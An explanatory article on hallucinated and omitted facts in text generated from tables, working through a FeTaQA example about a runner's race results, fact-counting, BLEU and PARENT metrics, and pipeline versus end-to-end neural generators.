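# Hallucinated and omitted facts in text generated from tables

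## What it means to invent or drop a fact from a table

Table-to-text generation, a branch of natural language generation, is the automatic writing of sentences from a table. Businesses and newsrooms have long used it for financial reports, weather reports and accounts of sports matches. In one form of the task, table question answering, a system answers a person's question in a sentence or two based on a table. The answer may contain a statement that the table contradicts or does not support, which researchers call a hallucination. It may also leave out necessary content, which is an omission.

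Older systems inserted values from the data into handwritten templates, and their text was usually correct but often stiff. Neural systems, which learn to write from examples, produce text that is fluent but not always factually correct, according to *Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025). The fluency adds to the risk. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) points out that readers are more likely to take a falsehood seriously when it is well written, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that hallucinated text is hard to spot at first glance.

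### One question and six answers

An example in *Localize, Retrieve and Fuse* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains both kinds of error. The question is which country the runner Leandro de Oliveira represented at the 2011 World Cross Country Championships, and how he placed. The table lists his competition results. The paper prints the following rows (row numbers added) under the banner "Representing Brazil".

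| Row | Year | Competition | Venue | Position | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | World Cross Country Championships | Punta Umbría, Spain | 73rd | 12 km |
| 2 | 2011 | World Cross Country Championships | Punta Umbría, Spain | 17th | Team - 12 km |
| 3 | 2011 | South American Road Mile Championships | Belém, Brazil | 1st | One mile |
| 4 | 2011 | South American Championships | Buenos Aires, Argentina | 1st | 1500m |
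| 5 | 2011 | Pan American Games | Guadalajara, México | 18th | 200m |

The question and table come from FeTaQA, a dataset that Nan, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) built to test this kind of question answering. It contains about 10,000 Wikipedia tables, each with a question and a full-sentence answer. Evaluators compare a model's output with the human-written answer, called the reference. Here, the reference gives the country as Brazil and the placing as 73rd in the 12 km race.

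Zhao and colleagues show answers from six systems. T5, BART and UniLM are general-purpose language models, and each read the whole table and wrote the answer in one step. TAPAS and MATE, which are built for tables, picked out cells, and T5 then wrote a sentence from those cells. TAG-QA, the system Zhao and colleagues propose, also picks cells before it writes. In the answers below, the runner's name is shortened to "Oliveira" and the event's name to "Championships", and the capitals are tidied.

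| System | Answer |
|---|---|
| T5 | Oliveira represented Brazil at the 2011 Championships and placed 17th. |
| BART | Oliveira represented Brazil at the 2011 Championships in the 12 km and finished 17th. |
| UniLM | Oliveira was representing Brazil at the 2011 Championships in Punta Umbría, Spain, finishing 73rd. |
| TAPAS | Oliveira represented Brazil at the 2011 Championships. |
| MATE | Oliveira finished in 37:10 and finished with 326 points. |
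| TAG-QA | Oliveira represented Brazil at the 2011 Championships and placed 73rd in the 12 km race. |

T5 and BART both wrote "17th", which is the Brazilian team's placing. Oliveira himself came 73rd, as the official results confirm in IAAF's *Senior Race Men* (2011). The table gives the team's placing directly below his, in a row with the same year, competition and venue. Both models therefore attached a real value to the wrong subject. TAPAS left out the placing, although the question asked for it.

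The figures 37:10 and 326 points in MATE's answer look invented only because the printed rows, which contain neither, are an excerpt. Oliveira's full competition record also has a notes column, with 37:10 beside the 12 km race and 326 points beside the team result. The time is correct, but the 326 points are Brazil's team score. A cross-country team's score is the sum of its scoring runners' places, and the four Brazilians came 73rd, 78th, 87th and 88th. MATE's answer attributes the team's score to one runner, which is the same mistake as "17th" in a different column. Zhao and colleagues describe the answer as irrelevant, which is true because it addresses neither half of the question, but their description doesn't mention the misplaced score.

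### Counting facts

The reference contains four facts: Brazil, the championships, 73rd and 12 km. Two fractions describe how well an answer matches them.

Fact precision = correct facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

Fact recall = reference facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the reference

T5's answer contains three facts (Brazil, the championships, 17th), and two of them agree with the reference, so its precision is 2/3, or 0.67. It gives two of the reference's four facts, so its recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The table below lists precision and recall for all six answers. It has two columns for precision because "correct" can mean that the fact is in the reference or that the full table supports it.

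| System | Facts in the answer | Precision, by reference | Precision, by full table | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Brazil, championships, 17th | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| BART | Brazil, championships, 12 km, 17th | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| UniLM | Brazil, championships, Punta Umbría, 73rd | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| TAPAS | Brazil, championships | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| MATE | 37:10, 326 points | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/4 |
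| TAG-QA | Brazil, championships, 73rd, 12 km | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |

TAPAS has perfect precision and half the recall. A system can keep its precision high by writing less, so neither number is of much use alone. The choice between checking facts against the table and checking them against the reference matters most for UniLM. Its answer includes the venue, which is in the table but not in the reference, so a count against the reference treats this true detail as an error. By that count UniLM and BART get the same score, although UniLM has the right placing and BART the wrong one. Another weakness of the method is that it weights all facts equally, so the championships, which the question had already named, count as much as the placing, which the reader wanted to know.

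Precision against the table corresponds to faithfulness, the degree to which the table supports the text. Recall corresponds to coverage, the share of the needed table content that the text expresses. Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Zhao and colleagues asked people to rate answers for faithfulness, but their instructions also required an answer to cover all the relevant information, so an omission could lower a score that seems to measure only hallucination.

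### What BLEU measures

Counting facts by hand is slow, and most studies rely on automatic scores. The best known is BLEU. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it for machine translation, as a quick and inexpensive substitute for human judges. It measures how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference. The formula, as *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives it, is:

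BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A repeated sequence counts only as many times as it appears in the reference. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r, and 1 otherwise.

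With the names written out in full, T5's answer has 15 words and the reference has 20. Only "17th" fails to match, so the four shares are 14/15, 13/14, 12/13 and 11/12. Their product is 11/15, and the fourth root of that is 0.925. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 20/15), or 0.717, and the final score is 0.66. If T5 had written "73rd", every sequence would have matched and the score would have been 0.72, so the error that makes the answer wrong lowers the score by about 0.05.

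The same calculation, ignoring capitals and punctuation, gives BART 0.65, TAPAS 0.51 and UniLM 0.43. UniLM is the only one of these four with the right placing, but it scores lowest. Its answer has "was representing" where the reference has "represented", and it adds the venue. Each difference breaks several matching sequences. MATE's answer shares no four-word sequence with the reference and scores 0. TAG-QA's answer is identical to the reference and scores 1.

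Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, so some of these accidents of wording average out, and they report it out of 100. But BLEU still measures how closely each output resembles one human sentence. It treats a wrong number as one mismatched word and gives it no more weight than a harmless change of verb.

### Why 12 km counts as missing

UniLM's answer gives the country and the placing, which is all that was asked for. Zhao and colleagues still list it among the answers that fail to cover the relevant information, because it omits the length of the race, "12 km".

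This case arose because the answers in Nan and colleagues' dataset were written before the questions. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) had built an earlier dataset, *ToTTo*, from Wikipedia sentences. Annotators highlighted the table cells that supported each sentence and deleted any phrase that those cells did not support. Other annotators then corrected the sentence so that it could stand without its original context. Nan and colleagues used these sentences as answers, kept the highlighted cells, and asked people to write a question to fit each answer. An answer could therefore easily contain more than its question asked for. Evaluators judged how far each question needed the full sentence as its answer, but some loose fits, like this one, remained.

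Later studies call the highlighted cells the relevant cells, and an answer that omits one counts as incomplete. That standard is defensible here because the table lists two placings for Oliveira under the same championships, and naming the race helps show which one is meant. Still, the standard reflects what one Wikipedia sentence happened to include. In both FeTaQA and the study by Zhao and colleagues, people also rated answers for adequacy, meaning whether an answer contains everything the question asks for. By that definition, UniLM's answer is adequate.

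More generally, omission is hard to define because it depends on which facts the text needed to include. Van Deemter discusses a definition by Dušek and Kasner based on logical consequence: a text contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from the text. This works for a system meant to express all of its input. But an answer to a question should leave out most of the table, so leaving something out is an omission only if the answer needed it. Hallucination does not depend on what was needed, since an answer of any length should follow from the table.

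### Contradicted, unsupported and untrue

Dušek and Kasner's definition groups texts that conflict with their input together with texts that are merely about something else. Van Deemter separates the two, using an example whose input describes a cheap Italian restaurant. The table below compares his example with the race example, taking the four facts in the reference as the input for the race.

| Relation of the text to its input | Restaurant | Race |
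|---|---|---|
| The text contains less | An Italian restaurant | Oliveira represented Brazil at the championships |
| The text contains everything and adds to it | An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | The reference, with the addition that it was 22 °C |
| Neither follows from the other, and they do not conflict | A vegetarian restaurant | Oliveira ran in 22 °C |
| The text contradicts the input | An affordable Norwegian restaurant | Oliveira placed 17th |

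Ji and colleagues call generated content an intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji and colleagues, 2024) covers both types by defining hallucination more broadly, as any content that the source data do not support.

"17th" is a contradiction, assuming a runner takes only one place in a race. A program that only checked whether each number appears somewhere in the table would miss it, because 17 does appear. To catch the error, the program would have to match the number to its row and that row to the person in the question. The temperature needs a different check, because the table has no cell to compare it with.

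Neither relation settles whether a statement is true. The IAAF sheet gives the temperature in Punta Umbría as 22 °C, so a model that added it would hallucinate with respect to the table but be right about the world. A model that repeated row 5 of the table would be faithful but almost certainly wrong. The row puts Oliveira 18th in the 200 metres at the Pan American Games, but he was a middle-distance runner who won the 1500 metres there, and the notes column gives a time of 3:53.44 for this row, far too slow for 200 metres. Van Deemter deliberately leaves real-world truth aside and considers only whether output and input match. Faithfulness, as a measure of table-to-text systems, also leaves it aside.

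### Selecting first or writing directly

Reiter and Dale's classical design, which van Miltenburg and Lin summarise, divides text generation into six steps: deciding what information to communicate, ordering it, choosing words and constructions, choosing how to refer to people and things, grouping the information into sentences, and producing the final text. For questions about tables, two stages are enough. Content selection picks the cells to use, and surface realisation turns them into sentences. A pipeline runs these stages separately, so the writing step receives only the selected cells, sometimes with the question or the page title. An end-to-end model writes the answer directly from the question and the whole table, with no separate record of which cells it used.

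A language model reads text as a sequence, so the table has to become a single string, a step called linearisation. For their end-to-end model, Nan and colleagues put the question first and then the rows, with a separator between rows and spaces between cells. They also copied the text of each merged cell into every cell it spanned, so a banner such as "Representing Brazil" appears in every column of its row.

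In a string of this kind, with the columns in the printed order, "73rd" and "17th" each follow the same eight words, which give the year, the competition and the venue. Only the words after the placing distinguish the two results, "12 km" in one case and "Team - 12 km" in the other. This does not prove that the layout caused the errors by T5 and BART, but it shows that the right and wrong cells appear in very similar contexts.

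A pipeline can be expected to omit facts because its writing step receives only the table cells that the selector passes on. If the cell with "73rd" is not among them, the writing step can only omit the placing or guess it. Apart from facts that the question or title already supplies, recall cannot be higher than the share of relevant cells that the selector found. That limit can be low. In the pipeline that Nan and colleagues built, the trained selector picked three cells on average, while the annotators had marked a median of six. The answer from TAPAS omits the placing, as expected, but the answer alone does not show whether the selector missed it or the writing step dropped it.

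An end-to-end model receives the whole table, including the cells that are irrelevant to the answer. The five printed rows contain four placings besides the correct one. Across FeTaQA, the relevant cells make up a median of 10.7% of the table, so in a typical case about nine cells in ten are possible sources of error. According to Zhao and colleagues, generating the answer in a single step keeps errors from building up between stages, but a long table can distract the model from the relevant cells. In their example, the end-to-end answers generally contain more information than those from TAPAS and MATE, but two of the three end-to-end answers contain a false placing.

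A system that selects cells first can still mix up rows, as MATE's answer shows. Zhao and colleagues pass the chosen cells to the model that writes the text as a list of column names and values, in the form "Rank is 1", with nothing to mark where one row ends and the next begins. If a selector picks 37:10 from Oliveira's row and 326 points from the team's, the model receives both values with no indication that they describe different competitors. This is probably why the answer gave Oliveira the team's score. Nan and colleagues suspected that their own pipeline did poorly partly because its selection was weak and partly because it lost the relations between the selected cells.

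## 2017 to 2019: the first neural generators and an early win for pipelines

Before neural models, most text generators were pipelines of handwritten rules. *Building applied natural language generation systems* (Reiter and Dale, 1997) set out the steps these pipelines followed, and *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) describes how the steps were usually grouped into three modules. A text planner chose and arranged the content, a sentence planner decided how to word it, and a realiser produced grammatical text.

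In this design, only the text planner decides which facts the reader gets. Reiter notes in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (1996) that sentence planning leaves the information unchanged. It may merge "Sam has high blood pressure" and "Sam has low blood sugar" into one sentence, but it keeps both facts. Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2024) describes a system built to write weather forecasts for the UK Met Office. Roughly, one rule checked whether the chance of rain stayed below 5% all day, another then classed the day as dry, and later rules worded this as "staying dry". A developer who doubts the phrase can trace it back to the numbers. Apart from software bugs, such a system does only what its rules specify, but writing and debugging the rules takes a lot of work. Van Miltenburg and Lin still consider rules and templates the most reliable way to generate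 text without human help, because these methods do not hallucinate.

### Basketball reports, checked fact by fact

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) tested how well neural generators could write long texts. Its dataset, RotoWire, pairs about 4,900 professionally written reports on NBA basketball games with each game's statistics, known as the box score. On average, a game has 628 records, such as a player's points or a team's rebounds, and a report has about 337 words. The neural models were all end-to-end, and some could copy values from the records.

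To check the output, Wiseman and colleagues built a second program that turns text back into records. In each sentence, it pairs every player, team or city with every number, and a classifier predicts which statistic, if any, connects the two. The program should recover the record (Miami Heat, 95, points) from a sentence reporting that Atlanta beat Miami 103–95. (The table printed with this example seems to have the two teams' rows swapped, so checking against it would mark the correct sentence wrong.) The classifier learned from the same reports and box scores by matching names and numbers in the text to records.

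The extracted facts give the same two fractions as the runner's example, with precision checked against the box score and recall against the human report. The table compares the best neural model, Conditional Copy, with a simple template system.

| Text | Supported facts per report | Precision, by box score | Recall, by human report | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 49.6 | 99.3% | 64.7% | 6.8 |
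| Conditional Copy | 12.8 | 71.8% | 27.2% | 14.5 |
| Human report (development set) | 12.8 | 91.8% | 100% | 100 |

By this measure, 28% of the facts in the best neural reports were wrong, and those reports omitted 73% of the facts in the human reports. Both figures include some measuring error. The extractor found support for only 91.8% of the facts in the human reports, so some of the errors counted against the neural model are probably the extractor's. The extractor also finds only about 60% of the facts it should. The omissions partly reflect taste, since two reporters would not pick the same facts from 628 records.

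Wiseman and colleagues also asked people to count how many facts in each sentence the box score supported and how many it contradicted. For Conditional Copy, the raters found an average of 3.05 supported and 1.48 contradicted facts per sentence, an error rate of 33%. But the raters also marked 26% of the facts in the human reports as wrong, which makes them look unreliable.

One generated report, on a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets, contains several errors. It gives both teams the same win–loss record, has the Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets, and names James Harden, who played for Houston, as one of Utah's leaders. It also has the Rockets winning "in front of their home crowd" after placing the game in Salt Lake City and giving Utah the win. Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the model wrote the phrase because it is common in such reports. The extractor would probably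 miss this error because the phrase contains no number to check.

The template system benefits from the same blind spot. It ends every report by saying that one team will next host the Dallas Mavericks and the other will visit the Bulls. The box score doesn't support this, and it must be false for most games, yet the system's precision is 99.3%. A rule-based system can still state invented facts if the person who wrote its rules included them.

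Systems also made these errors on short inputs. Reiter's blog post *hallucination in neural nlg* (2018) gives an example from a competition on restaurant descriptions. The input describes Cotto, a coffee shop near The Bakers. One system added that it had low prices, another left out that it was a coffee shop, and a third called it a pub. BLEU again barely penalizes such errors. If full stops count as words, "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" scores 0.44, and Reiter's true two-sentence description scores 0.48.

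### Five steps from facts to text

Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, tested whether the old division into steps would help neural models. They used WebNLG, a collection of 25,298 short texts that describe sets of up to seven facts. Each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object. One input has three triples about the football manager Massimo Drago:

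- A.C. Cesena, manager, Massimo Drago
- Massimo Drago, club, S.S.D. Potenza Calcio
- Massimo Drago, club, Calcio Catania

The table shows the ideal output of each step for this input, with shortened names and simplified grammatical labels. A to D are placeholders for Drago, Potenza, Catania and Cesena.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Ordering | club, club, manager |
| Structuring | Sentence 1: club, club. Sentence 2: manager. |
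| Lexicalisation (choosing the words) | A [play, past] for the club B and A's own club [be, past] C. A currently [manage, present progressive] D. |
| Referring expressions | Drago [play, past] for the club Potenza and his own club [be, past] Catania. He currently [manage, present progressive] Cesena. |
| Realisation | Drago played for the club Potenza and his own club was Catania. He is currently managing Cesena. |

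Neural networks carried out the first three steps. In the fourth, a network chose between names and pronouns for entities that appeared in its training data, and a rule inserted the plain name for any others. The last step used rules to inflect the verbs and choose the articles. The words "own" and "currently" come from the human reference, but the triples don't support them.

### Pipeline against end-to-end

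Castro Ferreira and colleagues built this pipeline with GRUs, which read their input one token at a time, and with Transformers, the design behind today's language models, which can take in the whole input at once. They also trained each kind of network end-to-end, to turn the triples directly into text. These networks learned only from WebNLG, without the general pretraining that later models have, so their scores are out of date.

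Five of the fifteen subject domains appeared only in the test set. The table gives results for the domains seen in training, the unseen ones and all of them together. Human raters scored each text from 1 to 7 on how clearly it expressed the data.

| System | BLEU: seen | BLEU: unseen | BLEU: all | Rating: seen | Rating: unseen | Rating: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pipeline | 56.35 | 38.92 | 51.68 | 5.49 | 3.64 | 4.87 |
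| Transformer, end-to-end | 50.79 | 5.88 | 31.88 | 5.15 | 3.81 | 4.70 |
| GRU, pipeline | 55.75 | 38.55 | 50.55 | 5.48 | 4.67 | 5.21 |
| GRU, end-to-end | 57.20 | 6.25 | 33.49 | 5.21 | 3.03 | 4.47 |
| Pipeline with random choices | 41.72 | 41.51 | 41.68 | 4.73 | 3.86 | 4.44 |
| Human text | – | – | – | 5.80 | 5.63 | 5.74 |

In *Pipeline Neural Data-to-text with Large Language Models*, Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with newer models and got the opposite result. They reprint the Transformer pipeline's score on unseen domains as 38.39, but the original figure is 38.92.

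Castro Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the pipelines produced more fluent texts that described the data better. The ratings clearly support this only for the GRU. For the Transformer, none of the differences in the meaning ratings is statistically significant, and on unseen domains the end-to-end version has the higher average, despite a BLEU score of only 5.88. The 35 crowdworkers gave about 2,100 ratings to 2,007 texts, so most texts had only one rater. Some raters may also have rated false sentences too highly because they were fluent.

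A closer reading favours the pipelines more clearly. Two members of the team read the texts for 75 inputs without knowing which system had produced them, and recorded how often a text expressed every triple and how often it added information that was not in the input.

| System | All triples expressed | Extra content |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pipeline | 68% | 8% |
| Transformer, end-to-end | 39% | 53% |
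| GRU, pipeline | 67% | 1% |
| GRU, end-to-end | 47% | 41% |
| UPF-FORGe (rule-based) | 91% | 0% |

The pipelines rarely added unsupported facts, but about a third of their texts still omitted some facts. UPF-FORGe, an older rule-based system, made the fewest errors of both kinds, but its developers had written rules for all fifteen domains, so none was really unseen.

### Why new subjects widened the gap

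The pipeline and end-to-end systems failed differently on an input about the singer Ace Wilder, which came from a domain not seen in training. The input gives her birthplace (Sweden), birth year (1982), occupation (songwriter) and musical background (solo singer). Of these four predicates, only birthplace and occupation had appeared in training. Both pipelines wrote that Wilder was born in Sweden and was a songwriter, and left out the other two facts. The end-to-end Transformer instead wrote about Elliot See, a test pilot born in Dallas. The end-to-end GRU also described a test pilot, in garbled text with repeated phrases.

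Separate tests of the pipelines' learned steps suggest that these steps were not why the pipelines coped better. On unseen domains, the GRU chose an acceptable order for 10% of inputs, compared with 35% for a random order. The networks also did worse than random choices at structuring and wording. The pipeline that chose at random had the highest BLEU score of all on unseen domains, 41.51.

The placeholders are a more likely explanation. The pipeline leaves a slot for each name and fills it from the input, so "Ace Wilder" can reach the text even if the name never appeared in the training data. An end-to-end network without placeholders has to produce the name itself, and apparently reuses names and sentences from training instead. Two entries from an earlier WebNLG competition fit this explanation. Melbourne used a single neural step but wrote placeholders and filled in the names afterwards.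 Its BLEU score fell from 54.52 on seen domains to 33.27 on unseen ones. ADAPT, which Castro Ferreira and colleagues describe as fully end-to-end, fell from 60.59 to 10.53.

The importance of the unseen domains is debatable. Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) concentrated on seen domains in *Step-by-Step*, arguing that any realistic system could be given a few example wordings for each relation. That is reasonable for a product with a fixed database, but less so for questions about arbitrary web tables, where new column names appear constantly.

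### A plan that a program can check

Moryossef and colleagues also split WebNLG generation into stages, but their planner doesn't use a neural network. The facts that John was born in London and works for IBM have 12 possible plans, which differ in the order of the facts, the direction in which each is expressed, and whether they share a sentence. The planner lists all the plans and picks the one that best matches patterns in the training texts. Every plan contains each input fact exactly once. A neural translation model then turns the planned sentences into English, one at a time.

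Moryossef manually checked 440 facts from seen domains in the output of this system and of a strong end-to-end model, without knowing which had produced each text.

| Outcome | With a plan | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed correctly | 417 | 360 |
| Omitted | 6 | 41 |
| Expressed wrongly | 17 | 39 |
| Added or repeated | 3 | 29 |

With repetitions counted as errors, fact precision was 95% for the system with a plan and 84% for the end-to-end model, and recall was 95% against 82%. Crowdworkers found the two systems about equally fluent. Their BLEU scores over the whole test set were 47.4 and 46.5, too close to show how many more errors the end-to-end model made. This is stronger evidence for planning than the comparison by Castro Ferreira and colleagues, because this end-to-end model had mechanisms for copying names and tracking which facts it had already used.

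The guarantee covers only the plan, because the neural generator can still drop or distort the plan's contents when it writes the text. But an explicit plan lets a program check whether every planned entity appears in the output. All of them appeared in 98.9% of sentences from domains seen in training, but in only 66.7% of sentences from unseen domains. The check tests only for entity names, not the relations between them, so it would pass "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders", a sentence the system wrote from a lower-ranked plan.

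### Errors that later steps cannot repair

A drawback of dividing the work into steps is error propagation, in which a mistake in one step passes to all the later ones. In the GRU pipeline of Castro Ferreira and colleagues, the ordering step should only rearrange the facts, but it is a network that generates a new list, and it can leave out facts that later steps could not restore. All the facts were still present for 77% of inputs after ordering, 73% after structuring, and 67% in the final text.

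Karki, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering via Web Extracted Tables and Pipelined Models*, collected questions that people had recently looked up online. Their pipeline first picks a table from a collection, then picks columns and rows, and returns the cells where these meet. If it picks the wrong table, the later steps can't find the right answer, except in the few cases where that table also contains it.

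On their development questions, the pipeline ranked the correct table first 72.3% of the time. Given the correct table, it found 72.3% of the answer cells (the match is a coincidence). If the two steps fail independently, recall for the whole pipeline should be about

0.723 × 0.723 = 0.52

The measured figure was 51.1%. On the training questions, the same calculation gives 56.0%, compared with a measured 56.8%. Karki and colleagues describe the errors as additive, but multiplication fits their results well. By multiplication, five steps that each keep 95% of the needed facts would together keep only 77%.

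### Content chosen in advance

Neither of the WebNLG comparisons tested this kind of selection. A WebNLG input is a set of at most seven linked facts, already chosen, and the text should express all of them. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), a follow-up to *Step-by-Step*, states that its setup leaves out content selection. Content selection is the hardest part of answering a question about a table, where most of the cells are irrelevant.

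The early win for pipelines therefore concerns arranging and wording facts, not finding them. The *Step-by-Step* planner also could not simply take in a whole table, because listing every possible plan soon becomes impossible as the number of facts grows. One input with four facts had 1,295 possible plans, and one with five had 9,460.

RotoWire did require systems to select which facts to report, but the neural models there were compared only with the template system, which reported a fixed set of statistics for each of the six highest scorers. The template system covered 65% of the facts in the human reports, more than twice the best neural model's share, but more than 80% of the facts it reported were not in the human reports.

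## 2019 to 2021: references that taught models to add facts, and scores built to catch it

Wiseman and colleagues blamed a false mention of a "home crowd" on the stock phrases of basketball reports. Several groups later traced such errors to the training texts, which often contain facts that the tables lack.

Much of the evidence comes from WikiBio, a dataset of 728,321 Wikipedia biographies. Each example pairs an infobox, the table of facts beside an article, with the article's first sentence as the reference text. Editors often write the two independently, so the sentence may contain facts that the infobox doesn't. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to check for such facts and found them in 62% of the references. The figure is approximate because the workers sometimes disagreed about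 what a table implies.

### How a model learns to add facts

*Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Frank Lino, whose infobox has a birth date, a birthplace and the caption "FBI surveillance photo". The reference adds that he was a caporegime in the Bonanno crime family and later an informant. A standard neural model, given the same infobox, wrote that he "is an American criminal defense attorney".

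Such a model writes one word at a time. During training, it receives a table and the beginning of the reference, and training raises the probability it assigns to the reference's next word. The model can find "October" in the table, but the table helps little with "caporegime", so there the model can improve mainly by learning which words tend to follow "is a" in biographies. After hundreds of thousands of examples, it has learned to state an occupation whether or not the table contains one.

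*Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2018) had already described this mechanism. Its example is the phrase "from 1914" in a sentence about a film-maker's marriage, where the table names the wife but gives no wedding date. Such phrases are so common in texts about marriages and club memberships that a model will produce them without any supporting fact.

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, looked for unsupported words in the reference sentences by comparing two models, one trained with the tables and the other on the sentences alone. If the model with the table predicted a different word from the one in the reference, and the other model gave the reference word a higher probability, that word probably had no support in the table. Each sentence got one of five noise labels based on its share of such words, and she trained a new model on the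 tables and labels together. For new tables, the model always received the cleanest label. A simpler version based the label on how many words in the sentence were missing from the table.

Raters judged 200 outputs from each system, and the table shows the share they found fully faithful. Structure-Aware Seq2Seq, an earlier system, had the best published BLEU score on WikiBio at the time.

| System | BLEU | Faithful sentences | Table cells covered |
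|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-Aware Seq2Seq | 45.4 | 41% | 4.7 |
| Standard model | 41.0 | 51% | 4.5 |
| Tian and colleagues | 38.1 | 68% | 4.1 |
| Standard model, word-overlap label | 36.5 | 76% | 4.3 |
| Standard model, two-model label | 36.1 | 66% | 4.5 |

The labels made the standard model much more faithful with little or no loss of coverage, but lowered its BLEU score by about five points. The system with the highest BLEU score was the least faithful. A model that adds facts that aren't in the table will sometimes match the reference, and even a wrong addition makes the output longer, which reduces BLEU's brevity penalty.

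The percentages also depend on what counts as support. Tian and colleagues reported that 66.4% of Structure-Aware Seq2Seq's sentences were faithful, against 41% in Filippova's evaluation. Their raters accepted a statement if either the table or the reference supported it, so a hallucination that matched the reference passed. Filippova's raters accepted only the table and general knowledge as support.

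References that leave out facts teach models to omit them. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) worked with restaurant descriptions whose writers had often skipped part of the input. They kept the descriptions, corrected the inputs to match, and retrained the same model. Its error rate, the number of added, missing and wrong facts divided by the number of facts in the input, fell from 4.27% to 0.12%. Nearly all the original errors were omissions. Correcting only the omissions in the training data lowered the rate to 0.53%, while correcting only the additions lowered it to 3.09%. BLEU barely changed, from 66.4 to 66.2.

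### PARENT: checking the table as well as the reference

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) for references that don't match their tables. Like BLEU, it works with sequences of one to four words. It also estimates how likely the table is to support each sequence g. The simplest estimate is

w(g) = words of g that appear anywhere in the table ÷ words in g

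For precision, a sequence in the output gets full credit if it matches the reference, and otherwise gets w(g). Let c(g) be the number of times g occurs in the output, and m(g) the number of those occurrences that the reference matches. For sequences of n words,

Pₙ = Σ [m(g) + (c(g) − m(g)) × w(g)] ÷ Σ c(g)

P = (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

Recall has two parts. The first compares the output with the reference, but weights each sequence by w(g), so the output loses little for omitting facts that the table doesn't contain. With r(g) as the count of g in the reference, and both sums running over the reference's sequences,

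Rₙ = Σ [m(g) × w(g)] ÷ Σ [r(g) × w(g)]

R(reference) = (R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄)^(1/4)

The second part measures how much of the table the output expresses. For each of the table's K values, it takes the largest number of the value's words that appear in the output in the same order, even with gaps, and divides by the value's length:

R(table) = (1/K) × Σ [words found in order ÷ words in the value]

The two parts combine into one recall figure, and precision and recall into one score:

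R = R(reference)^(1−λ) × R(table)^λ

PARENT = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The weight λ sets how much the table counts, and researchers can tune it to human judgements. Otherwise, 1 − λ is the reference's own R(table), so a reference that covers little of the table gets little weight. On WikiBio, this default gives an average λ of 0.6. A system's score is the average over all its outputs.

### A false sentence and a true one

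Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the score with the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His infobox gives his dates of birth and death, his birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and his occupation. The reference and two invented outputs all start with his name and dates and the words "was a drummer". They end differently:

- Reference: "in the Seattle band Silkworm."
- Sentence A: "in the California band Grateful Dead."
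- Sentence B: "from Seattle, Washington."

Sentence A is false, but sentence B is true and the table supports it. The calculation below counts punctuation marks as words and shows the credit each sentence gets for its sequences.

| Sequence length | A, BLEU | A, PARENT | B, BLEU | B, PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 20/23 | 20/23 | 18/21 | 20/21 |
| 2 words | 17/22 | 17/22 | 15/20 | 18.5/20 |
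| 3 words | 16/21 | 16/21 | 14/19 | 17.3/19 |
| 4 words | 15/20 | 15.25/20 | 13/18 | 16/18 |
| Combined precision | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

BLEU counts "Seattle, Washington" as an error because the reference doesn't contain that sequence, but PARENT gives it full credit because the table contains all of it. PARENT gives "from Seattle" half credit. The table doesn't contain "California", "Grateful" or "Dead", so PARENT gives sentence A almost no extra credit.

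Sentence B also has higher recall against the table because it includes the birthplace. Omitting "band Silkworm" doesn't lower either sentence's recall because it has a weight of zero. BLEU gives A 0.79 and B 0.73, after a small brevity penalty on B. PARENT ranks B higher, with 0.84 to A's 0.76.

To test PARENT more widely, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of sentences, mostly from 16 systems. PARENT's average correlation with the resulting rankings was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. It was much weaker at comparing individual sentences, giving the higher score to the sentence people preferred about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. It is therefore better suited to ranking systems than to checking a particular answer. The judges also weighed naturalness and informativeness, so the test didn't measure faithfulness alone.

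The combined score can also hide hallucination. Among Filippova's five systems, Structure-Aware Seq2Seq had the lowest PARENT precision (74.0), consistent with its poor faithfulness. But it covered more of the table and had the highest overall PARENT score (52.8). Precision and recall therefore need to be read separately.

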